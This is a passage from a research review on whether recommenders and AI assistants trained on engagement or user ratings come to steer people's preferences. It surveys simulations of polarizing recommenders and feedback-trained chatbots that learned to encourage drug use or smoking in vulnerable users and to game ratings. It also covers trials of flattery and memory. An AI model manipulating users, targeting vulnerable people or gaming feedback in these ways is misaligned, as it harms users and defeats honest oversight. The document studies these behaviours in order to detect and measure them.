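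Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is a more lifelike test of this kind. It also used Q-learning, but with a long horizon. After testing how left-wing users responded, the recommender showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter of the session and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing users, it did the opposite. It showed centrist users, whom it couldn't usefully polarize, what they already liked.

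The centrists serve as a control group, but their initial tastes also differed from those of the other users. A better control would be to retrain the recommender so that changing users' tastes could not raise its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude recommender, which tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one, scored about as well as the trained one. Yet training repeatedly led to the polarizing strategy. A small advantage may therefore be enough to make a system steer people, at least in a setting simple enough for it to find the best strategy.

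*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping assistant and found no such effect from a mild incentive to influence shoppers. The assistant harmed shoppers only when the researchers explicitly told it not to ask about an important feature of a rival product. But the test didn't let the assistant learn over repeated conversations, so it couldn't show what training for sales would have done.

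Toy settings also need a way to distinguish steering from poor tracking. An assistant that keeps recommending steakhouses to a new vegetarian might seem to be discouraging the change, when it may just have failed to notice it. Such failures appear to be common. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues tested 25 leading AI models on simulated users and recorded the cause of every change in preference. All 25 chose users' old preferences more often than random errors would explain. The changes came from events in the users' lives, so to test for steering, researchers could add changes that the assistant causes and see whether training makes it cause more of the profitable ones.

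### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave language models an opportunity of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users talked to it about a harmful habit, such as drug use. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged the habit.

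Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving most other users appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the same model gave different answers to two users who differed only in their character. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect a problem in this model, and a company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss it too.

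This is strong evidence that training can make a chatbot target vulnerable people, but it doesn't clearly show steering in the sense used here. The conversation lasted only one turn, and the chatbot adapted to a taste for encouragement that the gameable users had from the start.

In another setting, which comes closer to showing this, users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Its answers changed what users did, and that change raised its later ratings. To confirm that it left out the drawbacks because of those higher ratings, the researchers could retrain it with users whose later ratings didn't depend on their decision. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this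 setting is unrealistic.

Horizons of one or two turns were enough to produce these results. Extending the horizon to as many as ten turns didn't make the chatbots much more harmful, but the training was unstable, so a longer horizon might have more effect with better training methods.

Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before answering. The models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence for or against steering.

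Developers have since tried this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that the training significantly increased positive feedback in live A/B tests, but also gave models ways to game the feedback. The paper proposes optimizing for retention, engagement and trust. These goals would extend the horizon over which models are optimized, and a company could then compare the resulting models with those it had trained on immediate feedback.

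### Selection through launches

A company can steer people even if each of its algorithms optimizes only for the next click. Its engineers test several versions of the feed, launch the one with the best long-run engagement, and repeat the process starting from that version. This closely resembles population-based training, except that it selects whole versions of a product and each cycle may take months.

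Suppose the news app tests 20 versions every quarter, all equally good at predicting the next click. Each also happens to change readers in a way that raises or lowers their long-run clicks, with a standard deviation of 0.5% across versions. If the tests measure this effect perfectly, launching the best version raises long-run clicks by about 0.9% on average. After two years, the gains would add up to nearly 8%, all from changing readers, even if the engineers thought they were just improving the feed.

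YouTube developed one of its recommenders in similar steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that each stage became the control for the next, and that the gains in watch time were less than 1%. A company may therefore build a recommender from many small improvements. Any of these could come partly from changing viewers' preferences, though the figures don't show whether any did.

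Short tests limit how much a company can select for slow changes in preference. Longer holdouts would make such changes easier to detect, but also easier to select for. A company could avoid selecting for them by using the holdouts to check for influence and choosing what to launch on other grounds.

Researchers could use a company's past experiments to find out whether it has been selecting for influence. With a post-period or a common menu, they could estimate how much of each version's gain came from a lasting change in users. They could then work out which versions the company would have launched without that part of the gain. If those differed from the versions it did launch, the launch process would have steered users, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

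### Do the simulations assume what they find?

These researchers programmed their simulated users to be easy to influence, so the simulations can't show that real people change in these ways, or by how much. Krueger and colleagues say that users' preferences shift in their news recommender "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarize their simulated users, citing research in which this happened on social media.

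However, these experiments don't assume what the optimizer will learn. Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers followed the same rules with and without population-based training, but their interests shifted faster and further with it. Williams and colleagues started with a chatbot that had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful advice. They rewarded it for good ratings without telling it how to get them, so it could have stayed that way.

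The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of the effect. In the example with the left-wing user, polarization increased total clicks because each right-wing article raised the chance of later clicks by 5 percentage points. If it raised that chance by only half a point, more than 60 left-wing articles would have to follow the first right-wing one before it produced a net gain in clicks, so steering would never be worthwhile with 30 articles per user. Even when steering is worthwhile, the gain may be too small for a real system to find among everything else that affects clicks, as Freitas-Groff suspected in 2021.

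Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest learning how preferences change from a platform's records instead of making up the rules. They trained a model on 7,500 histories of simulated users and used it to predict the effects of new recommenders. They scored each recommender by combining engagement with how well the recommendations suited users' initial preferences and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The long-run recommender's true score was 6.33, but the model estimated 8.91. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences had a true score of 16.05, and the model estimated 14.87. The model ranked the two correctly but considerably overestimated the manipulative one's score.

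Real records may not be enough to tell whether the software tracks changing preferences or causes the change. The news app's engineers could instead use a randomized holdout to measure how much political videos change readers' preferences, then build a simulation in which the videos have the same effect. They could train the app's actual ranking software twice on the simulated readers, once with the normal score and once with the score modified so that preference changes cannot affect it. If the two versions chose different videos, the normal score would be giving the software an incentive to steer readers whose preferences change as much as those of the app's real readers.

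## What have experiments on AI assistants found?

AI assistants adapt to people through conversation, and what someone asks today may partly reflect yesterday's replies. So Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against treating repeated choices as evidence of a fixed preference. If someone takes more and more personal problems to a chatbot, the chatbot may have made them prefer it to their friends, or they may have been drifting away from their friends anyway. Researchers can test this more easily for assistants than for feeds because they can build their own chatbot and control what it remembers and how it treats people.

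### Giving people a partner they didn't choose

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,701 people. Participants described an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these preferences, and told people which kind they had. The pairs exchanged messages for five minutes. The chatbot (GPT-4o in the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the second) and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

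To see why the researchers ignored the stated choice, suppose that 65% of people prefer AI and that no conversation changes anyone's mind. If everyone got the partner they asked for, everyone who talked to the chatbot would choose AI again and everyone else would choose a human. The share choosing AI would differ by 100 percentage points between the two groups, although the conversations had no effect. With random assignment, about 65% of each group would choose AI, and the difference would be about zero.

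Recording the choice still let the researchers look for an effect separately in people who had wanted AI and people who hadn't, and they found one in both groups. Their coefficients imply that talking to the chatbot instead of a human multiplied the odds of choosing AI next time by about 4 among people who had first chosen AI, and by about 3.4 among people who had first chosen a human.

However, the gap between 70.1% and 45.5% doesn't show which conversation moved people. The published group sizes make it possible to compare the first choices with the later ones:

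| Partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. The first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", so these changes are only a rough guide. A third group that answered both questions without talking to anyone would have shown how much the wording mattered.

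People may also simply have learned what each partner was like. Those who got the chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Those who got a human found that person less judgmental than they had expected, by about 1.2 points. Their knowledge would then have changed rather than their preferences. The researchers could have given everyone a short sample of both kinds of conversation before the final question.

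The random assignment also had some flaws. If the software couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it switched the person to the chatbot. In the first experiment, a setting left on by mistake sent a batch of 50 people to the chatbot, so the researchers discarded 34 of them at random and recruited 34 others for the human condition. After assignment, they excluded 23% of the people in the human condition and 11% of those in the chatbot condition, mostly for technical problems or for conversations with too few messages. These problems probably don't explain the result. The groups' first choices differed by only 5.5 points, and Shi and colleagues got similar results when they included everyone who had talked to their assigned partner.

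### A month with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to daily prompts about personal matters, daily prompts about other subjects, or conversations about whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could tick both a chatbot and a human.

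| Conversations | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% or whether people would have warmed to AI that month anyway.

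The comparison between topics is better evidence because all three groups took part during the same month. After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues found that, compared with the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group, which was closest to ordinary use.

But the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. With about 327 people in each group, this difference is more than three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. Exclusions may have caused it, since the researchers left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly for missing daily tasks or surveys. If people with little interest in AI got tired of daily personal conversations and gave up, those who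 stayed would have been keener on AI from the beginning. They might also have been more likely to grow keener during the study, and adjusting for their first answers wouldn't fully correct for that.

The trial recorded what people said they would choose, but not whom they actually turned to. Most participants still said they would turn to humans. At least 15% of the personal group must have ticked both options at the end, because the two percentages add up to more than 115%.

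Shi and colleagues also found that people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. This finding has the same weakness as usage records. ChatGPT probably validates people more when they ask for support, and those people may have been becoming more inclined to choose AI for other reasons.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, gives a different impression. It covers loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not whom participants would choose to talk to. Personal conversations were associated with slightly less emotional dependence (0.06 lower on a five-point scale) and slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones.

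The two reports are compatible, because someone can be happy to discuss a problem with a chatbot without being upset when it is unavailable. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which depended on the assigned topic, so their comparison isn't purely between randomly assigned groups. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change during that week.

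### Memory or repetition

Unlike either part of this research, the five-day Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about people. Personal information made no clear difference to how quickly people grew closer to the assistant or came to see it as competent and useful. People in all three groups also became more accepting of friendship with chatbots and of telling them intimate things.

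Every participant used an assistant, so the trial can't show how much of this came from repetition. Random assignment only shows the effect of using one of the three assistants rather than another, and most of these differences were small or absent.

Some differences went in an unexpected direction. Compared with the group without personalization, people whose assistant remembered them were less likely afterwards to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, and people whose assistant had their answers to an intake survey were more comfortable asking human experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that has information about its user feels more like a machine, so it is a less convincing substitute for a person. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

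The groups also differed in more than memory. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the assistant's advice than people in the group without personalization, even though the assistant had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the assistants' instructions differed from the start, because only the personalized ones included guidance on using personal information. To isolate the effect of memory, they would have had to give all the assistants the same guidance and leave the space for memories empty in one group.

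A longer trial also found little effect of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For a random half, the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. But memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their emotional and social health. It did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points out of 100.

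A chatbot's memory can change what people talk about without changing what they want. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, people wrote more about their bodies when the chatbot remembered data from a wearable sensor. The chatbot had brought up the subject, so an analyst who saw only the people's messages might wrongly conclude that they had become more interested in their bodies.

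### Warmth and flattery

How an assistant behaves seems to matter more than what it remembers. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They made these versions with a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity. (Despite the name, this isn't steering in the sense used here.)

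After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the colder ones, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. People who had discussed personal matters scored 7.5 points higher than people who had discussed British politics. Moderately warm versions had the largest effect. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic (quicker to agree with people), so warmth may not fully explain their effect.

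In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later its warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated exposure matters. But they questioned the four-week group right after its last conversation and the single-conversation group a month after its only one. The effect may need many conversations, or it may fade within a month. Questioning the four-week group again a month later would have helped to tell which.

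*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. People generally preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

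These effects are small, and the assistant can't have produced them by learning about individuals, because it kept no memory of past conversations. People still came to feel better understood over the three weeks, whether the assistant was sycophantic or neutral.

### Which claims the trials support

Together, these trials provide fairly good evidence that an assistant's behavior can change people's stated preferences, at least for a while, but much less evidence that such changes raise an assistant's score.

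| Trial | What the researchers randomized | Did preferences change because of it? | Did the change raise a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, five minutes | AI or human partner | Yes, though perhaps only through new information | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Topic of conversation | Probably, but the groups differed at the start | Not tested |
| Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Personal information | Slightly, in mixed directions | Not tested |
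| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | Yes for warmth and topic, little sign for memory | Depends on the score |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophancy | Yes, by a small amount | Not tested |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why the choice of score matters. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had used the warmer versions were sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this difference grew. A company that scored its assistant by ratings would therefore see the advantage of warmth shrink as people changed, while one that counted return visits might see it grow. The trial can't confirm the effect on return visits, because participants were paid to keep to a fixed schedule.

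In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to the chatbot rated the conversation higher if they had asked for a chatbot, even though an automated analysis found its replies equally empathic either way. If exposure makes more people want AI, ratings might rise without any improvement in the replies. But the researchers couldn't randomize what people asked for, and those who asked for a chatbot may differ from the others in many ways.

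None of these trials tested for steering. The researchers chose how the assistants behaved, and didn't retrain the assistants on participants' reactions or vary what the training rewarded.

An experiment that did train models on people's ratings suggests that the same behaviour can arise in a simpler way. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people compared the models without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained models to the original, and the trained models were more sycophantic and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's.

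The original conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the ratings came only from those conversations, so the training couldn't have rewarded a reply for changing someone over the following weeks. The models became more flattering because people liked flattery immediately. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same preference in a separate study, where 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic assistant after trying three assistants.

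An assistant that learns to flatter people in this way is responding to a taste they already have. If it then makes them less inclined to ask their friends for advice, it changes their preferences as a side effect. reallyeli explains extreme content in feeds in much the same way, and the evidence on assistants so far fits this explanation at least as well as it fits steering.

### A trial that would go further

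A better trial would vary memory in several ways, last for months, and measure preferences after the assistant had gone. It could have five groups:

1. **No assistant:** people write a diary for ten minutes each weekday.
2. **Memory off:** the assistant starts every conversation afresh.
3. **Memory frozen:** the assistant remembers the first two weeks and nothing later.
4. **Memory borrowed:** the assistant adapts to someone else, whose first two weeks were similar.
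5. **Memory on:** the assistant keeps learning about its user.

For the first two weeks, the four assistant groups would use the same assistant without memory, while the software built a record for each person. The five treatments would then run for twelve weeks. All the assistants would have the same instructions for using personal information, to avoid the problem in the DeepMind experiment.

Borrowing is harder with an assistant than with a feed. A football fan may not notice that a feed has adapted to another football fan, but anyone will notice an assistant asking about a daughter they don't have. The software should therefore borrow only what the assistant has learned about how to treat the other user, such as how long to make replies, how often to offer sympathy and which subjects to raise. It should take facts from the current user's own record.

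At one turn in 20, the software would also generate the replies that the other three kinds of memory would have produced, and log them without showing them to the user. This would add about 15% to the number of replies. The researchers could then see how memory affects the replies, for instance how often only the assistant with an up-to-date memory invites its user to come back tomorrow. If the replies hardly ever differed, the researchers could conclude little about memory in general from finding no effect. As with ghost ads, they could compare groups only on the first difference.

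After the twelve weeks, everyone would go four weeks without the study's assistant. A survey company unconnected to the product would then offer each participant a free half-hour session about a personal matter, with either a trained human listener or an AI that knows nothing about them. Everyone would first see a sample of both. People who had dropped out should also get the offer.

Suppose that 22% of people would have chosen the AI session at the start, and that the trial produced these made-up results:

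| Group | Chooses the AI session |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 26% |
| Memory off | 30% |
| Memory frozen | 31% |
| Memory borrowed | 31% |
| Memory on | 36% |

Of the 14-point rise in the last group, 4 points would have happened without the assistant. An assistant with no memory would have added another 4, and memory would have added the remaining 6. Old memories and memories fitted to someone else would each account for only about 1 point, so most of memory's effect would come from the assistant continuing to adapt to its own user.

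Finally, everyone, including the diary writers, would get the same assistant without memory for a week, and nobody would be paid to use it. If the group that had used memory came back more often than the others, that earlier use would have raised the number of visits, which many companies might use as a score. But habit could also bring people back, so the researchers should check whether the extra visits came mainly from people who had chosen the AI session.

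### Cost, ethics and access

With 1,500 people per group at the end, a 5-point difference would be about three standard errors from zero, but a 1-point difference would be far too small to detect. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit 10,000 people.

Fourteen weeks of ten-minute conversations or diary entries, plus seven 20-minute surveys, would take each person 14 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate in both studies led by Kirk, participants would cost £168 each, or about £1.7 million in total. Computing, recruitment and the listeners would cost extra. A company could study people who already use its assistant and pay them only for the surveys, which would cost about £280,000. It would then need to recruit the group without an assistant separately, or persuade some users to stop using theirs.

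Studying an ordinary user base would also help avoid two problems that Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*: people who know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently, and those willing to take part may be unusual. But a company shouldn't experiment on users without asking them. People may tell an assistant about an illness or a failing marriage, and accepting a product's terms of service isn't consent to this trial.

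The trial could also harm people. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. If memory had an effect of that size, it would do this to about 65 extra people in a group of 1,500. Their participants also became sadder in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Researchers should watch for distress throughout, set stopping rules in advance, and help people prepare for the end of the trial.

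Some safeguards already exist. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm and sent them information about relationships with AI at the end. Akbulut and colleagues changed their assistants' instructions after a small pilot in which the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They also told participants afterwards which assistant each had used and let them delete their data. An experiment with borrowed memory would need both people's consent. Researchers could tell participants in advance that the assistant might adapt to them badly or not at all, and explain the details later.

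Academic researchers could run most of this trial without a company's permission. Kirk and colleagues used an openly available model, and Shi and colleagues built chatbots on commercial ones. Either approach would let researchers control the memory and log alternative replies. But they would be testing their own memory system, which might adapt to people much less effectively than a popular product's.

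Researchers would need the developer's cooperation to test a real product, as in the trial with OpenAI. The company could assign the groups and keep the logs, while an outside institute ran the surveys and published the analysis plan in advance. The company should record every change to the assistant during the trial, because critics of the 2020 Meta study objected that the standard feed had changed partway through.

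A test for steering would depend even more on the assistant's developer. Outsiders can retrain an open model and see whether it learns to change people's preferences when it is rewarded for doing so. But only the developer can retrain its own assistant with and without a reward for the changes it causes, and usually only the developer knows what the original training rewarded.
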